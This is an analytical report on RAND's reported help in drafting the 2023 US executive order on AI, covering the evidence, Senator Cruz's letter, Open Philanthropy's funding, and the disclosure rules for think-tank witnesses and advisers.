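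Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET, called for DNA screening, better management of the country's genomic data, and both mandatory and voluntary reporting of harm from AI. The order covered DNA screening and commissioned a study of the risks of training AI on biological data, but it did not set up general incident reporting. The witness list in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that Murdick had also appeared beside Matheny in June. Because CSET has ties to Matheny and Open Philanthropy, Murdick's proposals are not a fully independent comparison.

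Allen's testimony is a better comparison. By the loose standard Cruz applied to Alstott, the order also "captures" most of Allen's proposals. A 36-page order written after months of public argument was likely to resemble the advice of many specialists.

Some of the ideas predated the debate about large AI models. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's order cites and builds on that order and borrows several of its definitions. It added reports on large training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

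The health department first published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010. It issued a draft revision in April 2022, before Matheny joined RAND, and the final version in October 2023, a few weeks before the order. In the final version, the department asked suppliers to move towards screening sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the same length Alstott had given. Biden's order directed officials to use existing government guidance where appropriate.

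The cluster threshold had a precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's export controls of October 2022 defined a supercomputer by its operations per second within a given volume of space. Officials there had already written a rule about concentrated computing power, although for a different purpose and at a different scale.

### How much of the order falls outside RAND's proposals

Section 4.2 and the gene synthesis provisions in section 4.4 take up about a tenth of the order, or roughly three and a half of its 36 pages. Section 4 as a whole takes up a little under a quarter, and also covers subjects that are not in Alstott's recommendations, such as cybersecurity at banks, the labelling of government media, the security of federal data, and a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

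Most of the remaining pages have little connection with the three testimonies:

- Immigration: section 5 told officials to speed up visas for AI specialists, and to consider changes to the rules for visiting researchers and skilled workers.
- Labour: section 6 called for a study of AI's effects on jobs and for principles that employers could follow.
- Civil rights: section 7 dealt with discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing.
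- Consumers: section 8 covered health care, transport and education, among other services.
- Privacy: section 9 covered the personal data that agencies buy and research on techniques that protect privacy.
- Federal use: section 10 required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to manage the risks of their own systems.

These sections faintly resemble Matheny's March testimony in a few places. The testimony mentioned privacy-preserving machine learning and short federal appointments for AI experts, and the order promoted privacy techniques and the hiring of specialists. Matheny gave each proposal only a phrase or a sentence, and many other people had recommended the same things.

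Section 4.2, the disputed part of the order, is more important than its length suggests. Most of the order tells federal agencies to write reports, guidance or plans. Section 4.2 was one of the few parts that led directly to new duties for private companies, and it caused the main legal dispute over the order. If RAND staff shaped that section, they had a real influence on AI policy, but they would not have been responsible for the order as a whole. Their testimony to Congress would not explain the pages on visas or housing.

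### What the matching text can prove

The resemblances could come from RAND helping to write the order, from officials reading the testimony, or from sources that RAND and the White House shared. The order could also have influenced the testimony. The White House had announced by July, two months before Alstott testified, that it was developing an order. If he was already helping with the text, he knew roughly what Biden was going to do, and he may have used the hearing to ask Congress for measures an order could not provide. In that case, his six recommendations would resemble the order partly because he had seen a draft.

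The differences are equally hard to interpret. If RAND had written the original provision with a threshold of 10,000 chips and Commerce had raised it to 100,000, the published order would look less like RAND's testimony even though the provision came from RAND. The published text would be the same if RAND had never discussed clusters with the White House.

The order's most technical passages would be the most useful for tracing authorship, because outside drafting was most likely there. The threshold for computing clusters specifies a network speed as well as a capacity, and biological models have a separate threshold. A White House lawyer would have needed help to write these provisions, and RAND, the Commerce and Energy departments, AI companies and several universities all had people who could give it. RAND's three testimonies contain neither the network speed nor the biological threshold,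 so they don't help show who drafted these passages.

An official who worked on the text could still explain why the White House chose 10^26 instead of the lower figures other researchers were suggesting.

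## What journalists and members of Congress reported about RAND's drafting role

RAND has confirmed that its researchers advised the White House on the order. The stronger claim, that they supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, comes from a mid-December 2023 Politico article, which was based on an unnamed researcher and a recording of an October RAND staff meeting. Senator Ted Cruz and several news outlets repeated the claim without producing a draft or a new witness.

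### Politico's report, as others relayed it

Cruz's letter to Matheny of 13 September 2024, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, relays the article's main points:

- Matheny acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it.
- RAND's senior information scientist, which was Jeff Alstott's title, gave the White House substantial written drafts, as did other RAND staff.
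- They worked particularly on section 4, which contains the reporting requirements and the gene synthesis provisions.

Cruz wrote that Matheny "openly admitted" RAND's help, an odd description of a remark that Matheny made at a staff meeting and the public heard about some seven weeks later. The remark is still good evidence that RAND helped in some way. Although a chief executive has some reason to play up his organisation's influence to his staff, Matheny would have been foolish to invent the story in front of colleagues who might have done the work.

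A "substantial" draft of Section 4, which runs to about eight pages, might have been one page defining which models to cover or a version of the whole section. The claim is also only about what RAND gave the White House. The departments and the government's lawyers still had to review the text and could have rewritten or cut RAND's wording.

VentureBeat, citing Politico, reported that Matheny and Alstott worked together at the White House before joining RAND "last year", meaning 2022. If that is right, Alstott was at RAND months before Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift, so the gift is unlikely to have paid to recruit him, though it could have paid part of his salary afterwards.

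Other outlets made larger claims about RAND's role as they repeated the story. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) describes RAND as "drafting the final documents", which no other account supports. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion piece from March 2024, originally stated that RAND had drafted the order. An editor's note corrects this, and the piece now says RAND helped to "consult and guide" the order.

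Accounts also differed on how much Open Philanthropy gave RAND. VentureBeat reported more than $15 million, Cruz $16 million and the Daily Beast $25 million. The last figure is close to the $26.7 million that Good Ventures paid RAND in 2023, according to tax data, so the Daily Beast may have counted biosecurity funding that the others left out.

### RAND's replies

Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman in 2023, did not dispute that RAND had advised on the order. According to DailyAI, he said RAND exists to research important topics and share its findings and expertise with policymakers.

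Cruz wrote in his letter that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which he considered an attempt to minimise it. But Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site that is careless with other details, attributes almost the same words to an AI researcher, who it says complained to Politico that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions". Both people may have used the phrase, or one account may have the wrong speaker. If Cruz's account is correct, RAND acknowledged making initial recommendations and disagreed with the critic only about how much they mattered.

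Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center for work on biological threats and emerging technologies, gave VentureBeat a longer defence. He found the Politico article "conspiratorial" in tone, because RAND had supplied policymakers with research and analysis for decades. "It is literally what we do," he said. He said neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or even aware of it, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it unrelated to security. He did not name those parts, but he may have meant the gene synthesis provisions, since the centre worked on DNA synthesis screening.

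Nevo had just published a report on protecting model weights, a subject the order required companies to report on. He pointed out that the White House had included weight security in its voluntary commitments months earlier, which is a good reason to doubt that the provision came from his report. His lack of involvement is weaker evidence, because Matheny and Alstott were among his four co-authors. Alstott could have taken the report's ideas to the White House without Nevo knowing.

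In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda* quoted a RAND spokesperson, who said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" when policymakers asked for it.

This is consistent with what Matheny reportedly told staff in 2023, since a chief executive can say that his organisation helped with a document he never worked on himself. But the denial is narrow. Matheny knew about the work before the signing, he ran the institution that did it, and four months earlier he had publicly proposed reporting rules much like the order's. He had also hired Ben Buchanan, who worked closely on the text, into government. If the two men had discussed the order in any detail, "no role" would be misleading, but none of the published accounts reports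 such a conversation.

The 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with the claim about written drafts. Its phrase "technical expertise and analysis" could include a draft provision, but most people would take it to mean answers to questions. In its replies as reported, RAND neither confirmed nor denied that its staff wrote text for the order.

By 2025, RAND also had more reason to play down its part in the order. Trump had rescinded it, most of RAND's revenue came from the federal government, and Fox News was presenting Matheny as a possible obstacle to the president's plans. The spokesperson stressed RAND's work on subjects in Trump's AI plan and its wish to help his administration.

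### How well the evidence supports each claim

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| RAND researchers advised the White House on the order | Politico's report; RAND's confirmation in 2023 and 2025 | Strong |
| Matheny told staff that RAND had helped with drafting | A recording, reported by one outlet | Fairly strong, and consistent with RAND's replies |
| RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts | An unnamed source in the same report; RAND has not clearly confirmed or denied it | Moderate |
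| The drafts were mainly for section 4 | The same report; some overlap with RAND's testimony to Congress | Moderate |
| The White House used RAND's wording | No published draft to compare with the order | Weak |
| RAND wrote the final text or the whole order | One outlet's gloss and another's withdrawn statement | Almost none |

An unnamed source can be reliable, and Politico's reporter presumably knew who the researcher was and could judge how the researcher had learned about the drafts. Readers can't tell whether the researcher saw the drafts, helped to write them or heard about them from a colleague, which affects how much weight to give the account.

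### Technical help or policymaking?

According to Liberty Nation, the researcher who complained to Politico said RAND would have been a "technical assistance operation" if it had only helped the Biden administration write and carry out its own priorities. The researcher said RAND had become an "influence operation" because it recommended key provisions itself.

The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to this order. Suppose an official had already decided that companies should report their largest training runs, and asked RAND how to define "largest". A researcher who suggested 10^26 operations would be giving technical help, even though the number determines which companies have to report. If the official had instead asked what the order should do about AI, and the researcher had proposed a reporting requirement, that would be a policy recommendation.

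RAND's statement that policymakers asked for its help doesn't settle which of these happened, because an official could have made either request. The official might have asked only after hearing RAND's proposal. The timing of the July 2023 voluntary commitments suggests that the White House needed help mainly with the details of a reporting rule.

Nevo's reply convincingly rebuts the charge that RAND acted improperly. RAND recommends policies openly and often, and Alstott had given Congress six recommendations the month before the signing. "Influence operation" usually refers to covert propaganda, so it is a poor description of a think tank answering officials' questions. But Nevo's appeal to RAND's long history leaves out that a private donor's gift may have paid for some of its advice to the government in 2023, whereas the government had paid for that advice for most of the preceding decades.

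Fox News reported that in 2017, when Matheny was director of the intelligence research agency IARPA, he told an effective altruism forum that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" that effective altruists should be picking. He said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that experts at contractors and think tanks could influence the government from outside. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since acted on every part of this plan by placing people who shared his fears about AI.

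RAND replied that Matheny wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service and thinks good policy needs a wide range of views. The speech is much better evidence than the former official's accusation, because the words are Matheny's own and the official gave no example involving the order. It shows that he saw think tanks as a way to influence government two years before he founded CSET and five years before he took over at RAND. But people with many other causes give similar career advice, and the speech is not evidence of who wrote section 4.

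### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Other critics objected to RAND's choice of problems, arguing that effective altruists pay so much attention to future catastrophes that policymakers neglect the harm AI is already doing. DailyAI gave racial bias and copyright infringement as examples, and VentureBeat added misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity problems.

The press reported this complaint before Biden signed the order. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed an earlier Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three worked for the senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Critics feared that a focus on long-term risks would benefit tech companies by diverting Congress from "more immediate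 rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. That explains why the same people keep appearing, but it does not show that they chose the right problems. RAND's spokesperson told Fox News in 2025 that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND looks at AI, and that its researchers study opportunities as well as threats.

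Open Philanthropy gave a similar answer when Fortune (2025) asked about criticism from Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. A spokesperson said that technology and science had "drastically improved human well-being" and that much of Open Philanthropy's work was on those areas. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the funder is against technology, but it does not address the worry that its money draws attention away from present harms.

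The order has separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and the provisions closest to RAND's proposals take up about a tenth of the text. So even if RAND's staff drew the White House's attention to catastrophic risks, they did not crowd out the other subjects.

A critic could answer that the number of pages is misleading, because the order required companies to report on their largest models, whereas most of its civil rights provisions told agencies to write guidance or hold meetings. The law explains at least part of this difference. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law about national defence, and would have had a much weaker case for using it to make companies report on bias in hiring software. The crowding-out argument is stronger when applied to Congress, which can legislate on either subject but has little time for both.

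### Did the reporting rules favour large firms?

DailyAI also suggested that regulation might help the largest AI companies by holding back developers who publish their models for anyone to use. It cited a memo in which Luke Sernau of Google warned that these open-source developers were catching up with Google and OpenAI. Cruz likewise argued that the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies".

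The thresholds make this unlikely for the reporting requirement itself. One of the open models DailyAI mentioned was Meta's LLaMA. The largest version of the first LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and learned from about 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

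This is about 1/180 of the order's general threshold of 10^26. A small company could have trained a model of that size without reporting anything to the Commerce Department. The companies that supposedly benefited from the rule were the most likely to have to report.

The fear makes more sense as a prediction about later rules. The order called for a consultation on models with freely available weights, and Alstott had publicly supported giving the government power to hold back unsafe models. The order contained no rule of that kind, but one could have hurt open-source developers much more than a report would, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

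The critics also disagreed about how the large firms would benefit. Those in Lazzaro's newsletter feared that the firms would escape regulation, while Cruz feared that they would welcome it because it would burden smaller rivals more.

### The House committee's letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House science committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, about its new AI Safety Institute, which planned to pay outside groups for research on AI safety. They asked NIST to choose those groups openly and hold them to normal scientific standards, and they requested a briefing for their staff. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories as Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman; Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat; and their counterparts on two subcommittees.

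The members wrote that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after experts have criticised it. They also said that researchers did not agree on the field's scope or definitions. They warned NIST against rushing, because it could take years to develop good tests for successive generations of language models.

DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) quotes a harsher passage from the letter, in which the members complained that some organisations made claims about the risks or benefits of AI without evidence, did research that others could not reproduce, or skipped peer review. The letter's text did not name RAND, but it linked to a RAND report as an example of the problem. That report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, concluded that language models could help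 someone plan and carry out such an attack.

The letter's reference to RAND supports only the conclusion that committee members thought at least one RAND report fell short of the standards NIST should expect. DailyAI inferred more broadly that the committee was worried about RAND's continuing influence on AI regulation. The members wrote the letter a day or two before Politico's article appeared, so they were not reacting to it. Readers of DailyAI's 27 December account could easily think they were, because it discusses the letter alongside the news about the order.

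The evidence for a planned partnership between NIST and RAND is weak. DailyAI wrote that the institute had "reportedly" engaged two outside groups, which NIST would not name, and only suggested that RAND might be one of them. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* covered the letter without mentioning RAND. Neither outlet reported an answer from NIST, and both articles appeared too early to show whether NIST later gave RAND an award.

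A partnership would have mattered because NIST also had to write the guidance on red-team tests, whose results companies would report to the government under section 4.2. RAND could then have influenced both how the White House wrote the section and how the government carried it out. But as a partner, RAND would have been working for the government, under a grant or contract that Congress could examine.

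### What Cruz asked RAND

Cruz gave Matheny two weeks, until 27 September 2024, to answer five requests. The first three come from the letter and the other two from Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), a summary of it:

1. Explain in detail what part RAND played in drafting the order.
2. Name everyone at RAND who worked on the order or advised the government about it before publication, everyone RAND had since hired from the federal government, and everyone whom another organisation had paid for their work at RAND since January 2021.
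3. List all federal grants and contracts since January 2021 that concerned AI, misinformation or related subjects.
4. List RAND's meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023.
5. Provide all the documents and research RAND had given the federal government since January 2021.

Cruz's first, second and fourth requests were well chosen to find out who had helped with the order and when. The fifth, at least as the Benton Institute summarises it, was far too broad. RAND runs four federally funded research centres, and the request covered almost four years of their work, some of it presumably classified.

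None of the requests was directly about how RAND had spent Open Philanthropy's gifts, even though the letter cites the $16 million as a reason for suspicion. The second request came closest, because part of it concerned people whom another organisation had paid. That would cover a visiting fellow with an outside salary, but probably not a RAND employee whose salary RAND paid out of a gift. Even a complete answer would therefore have revealed more about who helped with the drafting than about who funded it.

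Cruz was then the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could not issue a subpoena on his own. He gave an email address for whistleblowers and encouraged people who knew about RAND's work to write to his office. It is unclear what RAND told him or whether its answer is public.

### How far Cruz relied on Politico

Cruz's evidence about the drafting came almost entirely from Politico, so his letter is not an independent source for the claim that RAND wrote drafts. The Senate Commerce Committee's copy of the letter cites the Politico article for Matheny's remark, the spokesperson's reply and the written drafts. For the drafts, it also cites a March 2024 RAND Q&A on existential risk, without explaining what that adds. Cruz's only other argument was that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, which overstates the match.

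The letter also contains errors that are easier to check. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was the grantmaker of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, but Anthropic did not own or run Open Philanthropy. Cruz also wrote that officials could monitor every company considering developing an AI model, but the reporting requirement applied only to the largest models and computing clusters.

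### Cruz's separate claim about censorship

Much of the letter is about something else. Cruz argued that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to suppress opinions it disliked, that RAND had helped, and that the AI order would extend the same censorship to AI. Politico's report about drafting gives no support to this, and Cruz offered different evidence for it:

- In September 2021 and June 2022, the Department of Homeland Security gave RAND contracts for research on misinformation.
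- In May 2023, a RAND report on virtual worlds discussed tracking "false and misleading information" there. Cruz described this as a call for government spying.
- In April 2024, a RAND paper on generative AI suggested that the government set basic requirements for content moderation, or make AI developers liable for content.

These documents show that RAND studied misinformation and that the government paid for some of the work, but not that RAND got anyone's posts removed. The department awarded both contracts before Matheny took over at RAND in July 2022. According to a footnote in the letter, the administration froze millions of dollars for such research that summer after a public outcry. The April 2024 paper came out almost six months after Biden signed the order, so at most it is evidence of RAND's later views.

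Cruz claimed that the people and organisations behind the order were "the very same ones" who had helped with censorship, but he named nobody who had worked on both. The only link he offered was RAND, which had about 2,000 staff working on subjects from policing to air power. Public money also paid for the contracts, so they are not evidence of what Open Philanthropy's gifts bought.

The charge does not fit section 4.2 well either. The section gave officials no power over what a model could say. The only danger in its interim list of red-team tests that a suspicious reader might connect to speech is the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and that is about a model acting through software. Another part of section 4 dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which is closer to Cruz's concern, but Alstott had not recommended it.

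Cruz's complaint is also nearly the opposite of the one VentureBeat reported. He accused RAND of being too eager to fight misinformation, which the critics in VentureBeat's article listed among the present harms that effective altruists neglect.

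## Disclosure of the funding and tests of RAND's independence

RAND and Open Philanthropy both disclosed the funding, but no rule required either to tell the officials and members of Congress RAND was advising. RAND publicly thanked Open Philanthropy as a major contributor on 18 May 2023, five weeks before Matheny testified to the House science committee. Neither he nor Alstott named Open Philanthropy in written testimony that year. RAND's help with the order was harder to discover than the funding. Matheny mentioned it at a staff meeting in October, and the public learned of it from Politico in December.

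### When the gifts became public

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May 2023 | RAND thanks Open Philanthropy as a major contributor |
| 22 June 2023 | Matheny testifies to the House without naming the funder |
| 19 September 2023 | Alstott testifies to the Senate without naming the funder |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| December 2023 | Politico reports RAND's drafting help, and VentureBeat puts the gifts at more than $15 million |
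| 21 June 2024 | Latest date by which Open Philanthropy's pages on both 2023 gifts were online |
| October 2026 | RAND updates its donor list for the year to September 2025, which includes a gift recommended by Coefficient Giving |

Open Philanthropy's grant pages give the month of each award but not the date the page was published. Open Philanthropy wrote of the October 2023 gift that Matheny "has allocated this funding across multiple initiatives", so it must have written that sentence after he decided how to divide the money.

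Open Philanthropy can take a long time to publish a page about a grant. Good Ventures awarded the Vermont marijuana grant in July 2014, but the page appeared only after RAND had finished the study. Open Philanthropy attributed this to "significant delays" in preparing the write-up. With a similar delay in 2023, the page about the April gift would have appeared at about the time Biden signed the order.

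Open Philanthropy probably disclosed its gifts more quickly in 2023. In December the press reported a figure of more than $15 million, which probably included the October gift, because the April gift was only $5.5 million. The firmest date for the pages on the two gifts is 21 June 2024, when they were last visited according to a footnote in Cruz's letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. It is uncertain whether a White House official could have read either page before the order was signed.

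In May 2023, RAND listed Open Philanthropy among donors of at least $5 million, an amount close to the size of the April gift. This acknowledgement is the best evidence that the funding was disclosed early.

RAND also publishes an annual list of funders that provided at least $100,000. The list online in October 2026 covers the year to September 2025. If RAND followed a similar timetable in 2023, the list available when Biden signed the order covered the year to September 2022, before the first AI gift.

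The current list is also hard to search. RAND names Coefficient Giving only in an entry for the National Philanthropic Trust, so a reader searching for Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures would not find it. The Trust appears again under gifts for particular purposes, but RAND does not name who recommended that money. It also lists Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, which manage giving funds for other people, without naming who recommended the gifts. RAND therefore disclosed more about Coefficient Giving's unrestricted gift than about these others.

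RAND reports total contributions of $59.2 million but doesn't give an amount for any single donor, so readers can't tell from this who gave $100,000 and who gave $10 million. To learn the size of a gift, they have to check the donor's website or tax filings. Good Ventures, for example, lists the amount and month of the May 2025 gift on its website.

### What Matheny and Alstott told Congress

Both men's testimony carries the same two footnotes. The first is a disclaimer that the opinions are the witness's own. The second describes RAND's safeguards, which include quality checks on research, screening of projects for conflicts of interest, and "disclosure of the source of funding of published research". It then states that the testimony "is not a research publication", although witnesses routinely draw on RAND's research.

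If a witness cites a RAND study, a reader can look up what RAND disclosed about its funding, but when he cites none, the reader has no disclosure to check. Matheny cited only a Stanford ranking of countries' strength in AI, and Alstott cited only Matheny. Neither cited a RAND report for the 10^26 threshold or the proposed reporting rules, so a reader could not trace who had paid for the work behind them.

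RAND's promise to disclose funding also does not cover its help with the order, because a draft provision that a researcher sends to the White House is neither published nor a research report.

RAND treats testimony as a kind of publication, numbering the documents and posting them on its website as a series. The web page for Matheny's March testimony carries a general notice that RAND's publications do not necessarily reflect the views of its clients and sponsors, but it does not name any sponsors. The omission matters less for the March testimony because Open Philanthropy had not yet made its first AI gift, although Matheny may have known that one was coming.

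In June, Matheny introduced himself to the committee by listing his government posts and RAND's four federally funded research centres. He left out CSET, the one part of his career that Open Philanthropy had largely paid for. The need to be brief may explain the omission, since his government jobs were better evidence that he knew the subject. But the committee heard about RAND's ties to the government without hearing that it also had ties to a private funder with strong views on AI.

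RAND has more than 380 clients and donors, and the April gift was only about 1 per cent of its revenue. A defender could argue that nobody would read a full list. These are good reasons not to list every donor, but weaker reasons to leave out a single sentence naming the donor that may have paid for a large share of RAND's work on the subject of the hearing.

### What the House and Senate required

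The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, which the science committee uses, requires private witnesses to list two kinds of money from the previous 36 months if it relates to the subject of the hearing: federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments. A gift from an American foundation is neither, so Matheny could have completed the form fully and honestly in June 2023 without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

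Witnesses must also disclose whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject. Representative Katie Porter introduced this requirement in 2021, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) still includes it. The requirement covers a witness's own duties, so it would not have revealed RAND's donors. It could have revealed Matheny's Anthropic trusteeship if he had testified to a House committee that autumn.

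Many witnesses avoid listing their employer's funding on the form by declaring that they speak only for themselves. *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, an article in Responsible Statecraft, found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021 had done so. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less militarised foreign policy.

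A House Rules Committee spokesman told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that a witness's duty to disclose an employer's funding depends on the wording of the invitation, according to POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*. A committee that invites an expert as an individual does not require disclosure of the employer's funding. POGO objected that these witnesses still gain credibility from their employer's name. Matheny introduced himself as RAND's chief executive in the opening lines of his testimony, though he said in a footnote that he did not intend to speak for RAND. The disclosure form did not cover Open Philanthropy's gifts, whether he testified as an individual or for RAND.

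Even the limited rule worked unevenly. POGO looked at witnesses from outside government who testified to three committees between 2016 and 2018. About 10 per cent of those before the Foreign Affairs Committee had not filed a form. About 77 per cent of those before the Armed Services Committee had no form online, partly because the committee had not posted all the forms it received. The only penalty POGO found for breaking the rule was the risk that a member might criticise the witness on the House floor. However, Matthews (2024) signed the *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* below a warning that knowingly giving a committee false material information is a crime.

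The Senate, where Matheny testified in March and Alstott in September, had no such form. Responsible Statecraft reports that Senate witnesses do not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), they generally have to submit a written statement at least a day in advance. Senators can question a witness at the hearing and often send more questions in writing afterwards, so any member of Alstott's subcommittee could have asked who was paying for RAND's work on AI.

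House committees can ask about private money. The Armed Services Committee asks about funding from weapons manufacturers, and at a hearing on drones, a witness from the Hudson Institute, another think tank, named three companies with a stake in the programme. A science committee could similarly ask about donors with an interest in AI policy.

### Lobbying law and advice to the White House

These rules apply to hearings, so they did not cover what RAND's staff told the White House. The most relevant law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires organisations that employ lobbyists to register with Congress and report their spending and the subjects they lobbied on. Its definition of lobbying includes contacts with White House staff about an executive order, so advice on a draft could count, even from a nonprofit with no client to represent.

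Two provisions of the Act make it unlikely that RAND had to register for this work. One exempts written information that an official has specifically requested. The other treats an employee as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of her working time for that client on lobbying over three months. RAND told Fox News in 2025 that policymakers had asked for its help. If an official had asked for a definition of a large computing cluster and a researcher had written one, the exemption would probably apply. The exemption would be harder to apply to an unrequested draft of section 4, but the researcher might still have spent too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist.

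Registration might not have put Open Philanthropy's name on the record anyway. A registered organisation has to name an outside funder of its lobbying only if the funder also takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying.

Tax law has a similar gap. The limits on lobbying by charities apply to legislation, which does not include executive orders, so RAND could help with an executive order without using any of its lobbying allowance.

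The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that giving to think tanks can be as valuable to a donor as hiring lobbyists, because the rules are looser. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a brief from January 2025, quotes him and adds that think-tank staff advise officials and help draft legislation, largely out of public view. RAND's part in the order fits that description. But unlike a paid lobbyist, who works for a client's stated goal, a RAND researcher may never have heard from the donor.

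### RAND's policy on conflicts of interest

The Quincy Institute called RAND's conflict-of-interest policy "robust". RAND does not accept research funding or gifts from firms whose main business is supplying the American military with equipment or services, because those firms could gain from its findings, for example when it compares two fighter aircraft for the Air Force.

Open Philanthropy had an interest in the policy but sold nothing to the government, so a rule of that kind would not exclude it. The nearest thing to a commercial interest was Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. RAND has not said publicly whether it considered that stake when it accepted the gifts.

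RAND's practice of screening projects is also harder to apply to discretionary gifts. When an agency commissions a study, RAND knows the sponsor and the question before it starts, and can check for a conflict between them. When Matheny accepted the April 2023 gift, much of the work it would support did not yet exist, so someone at RAND would have had to check each later project against the donor's interests, including any the chief executive chose.

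RAND says in its list of funders that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. Nearly every think tank makes a similar claim. The footnote to the testimony is more useful because it names procedures, such as review before publication, that an outsider could in principle check. Those procedures apply to research, and RAND has not published any account of how it reviews a draft that its staff send to the White House.

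### Funding statements in RAND's reports on AI

RAND's early reports on AI tended to credit gifts from its supporters as a group. By 2025, some reports from its Technology and Security Policy Center listed the donors, including Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Readers of those reports no longer have to find a separate web page to learn that Open Philanthropy was involved.

Even with the longer statements, a reader cannot tell who paid for a particular report. Suppose ten donors give to one research fund and RAND names all ten in every report the fund supports. One may have given 80 per cent of the money and another 1 per cent. RAND may not be able to attribute a given study to any one of them, because the money is mixed. Publishing each donor's share of the fund for the year would be more informative than a list of names, and would not require RAND to trace individual dollars.

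Project grants are easier to describe, and Open Philanthropy published a detailed account of the Vermont study. RAND staff reviewed it before it went online. This was a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but it means that the fullest public description of Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND was not entirely independent of RAND.

### RAND in the transparency rankings

The international project Transparify last rated think tanks' financial openness in 2018, five years before the gifts. The Quincy Institute has since built a tracker of think-tank funding, with a score from zero to five stars based on five questions. Applied to RAND's list for the year to September 2025, they give this result:

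| Question | RAND's list | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a public list of donors? | Yes | 1 |
| Is it free of anonymous donors of $10,000 or more? | Yes, though the list starts at $100,000 | 1 |
| Is it updated every year? | Apparently | 1 |
| Does it give exact amounts? (two stars) | No | 0 |
| If not, does it sort donors into at least four ranges by size? | No | 0 |

Three stars would make RAND "partially transparent" on the Quincy Institute's scale. Of the 50 think tanks in the first edition, 23 were in that group, nine ranked higher, and 18 disclosed no donors. The institute gave itself four stars and notes in its brief that it employs the authors.

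Grouping donors by gift size would raise RAND's score and would have helped in this dispute. Brookings, according to POGO, uses ten ranges, the highest of which is $2 million and above. A similar list from RAND for 2023 would have shown that Open Philanthropy was one of its largest donors. RAND gave some of that information in its May 2023 acknowledgement, so it is a little surprising that its current list has no ranges.

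RAND is still more open than many of its peers. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, which announced the tracker's 2026 edition, reported that about 40 per cent of think tanks disclose no donors. The tracker now covers 75 think tanks. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) found that 35 per cent of the North American think tanks that answered a survey disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 per cent in Asia and 58 per cent in Africa.

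The tracker records funding from foreign governments, the American government and Pentagon contractors, but not from foundations. Its entry for RAND therefore lists more than $1.4 billion in federal money for 2019 to 2023 but not Open Philanthropy's gifts.

### The biological-attack study

Another test of RAND's independence is whether it publishes findings that weaken its donors' case. One argument for regulating AI was that language models might help terrorists build biological weapons, a danger that worried both Open Philanthropy and Matheny.

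In September 2023, Alstott told the Senate subcommittee that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He said they could help with the conception, design and implementation of an attack, but cited no study for this. RAND's first report on the subject contained a similar warning.

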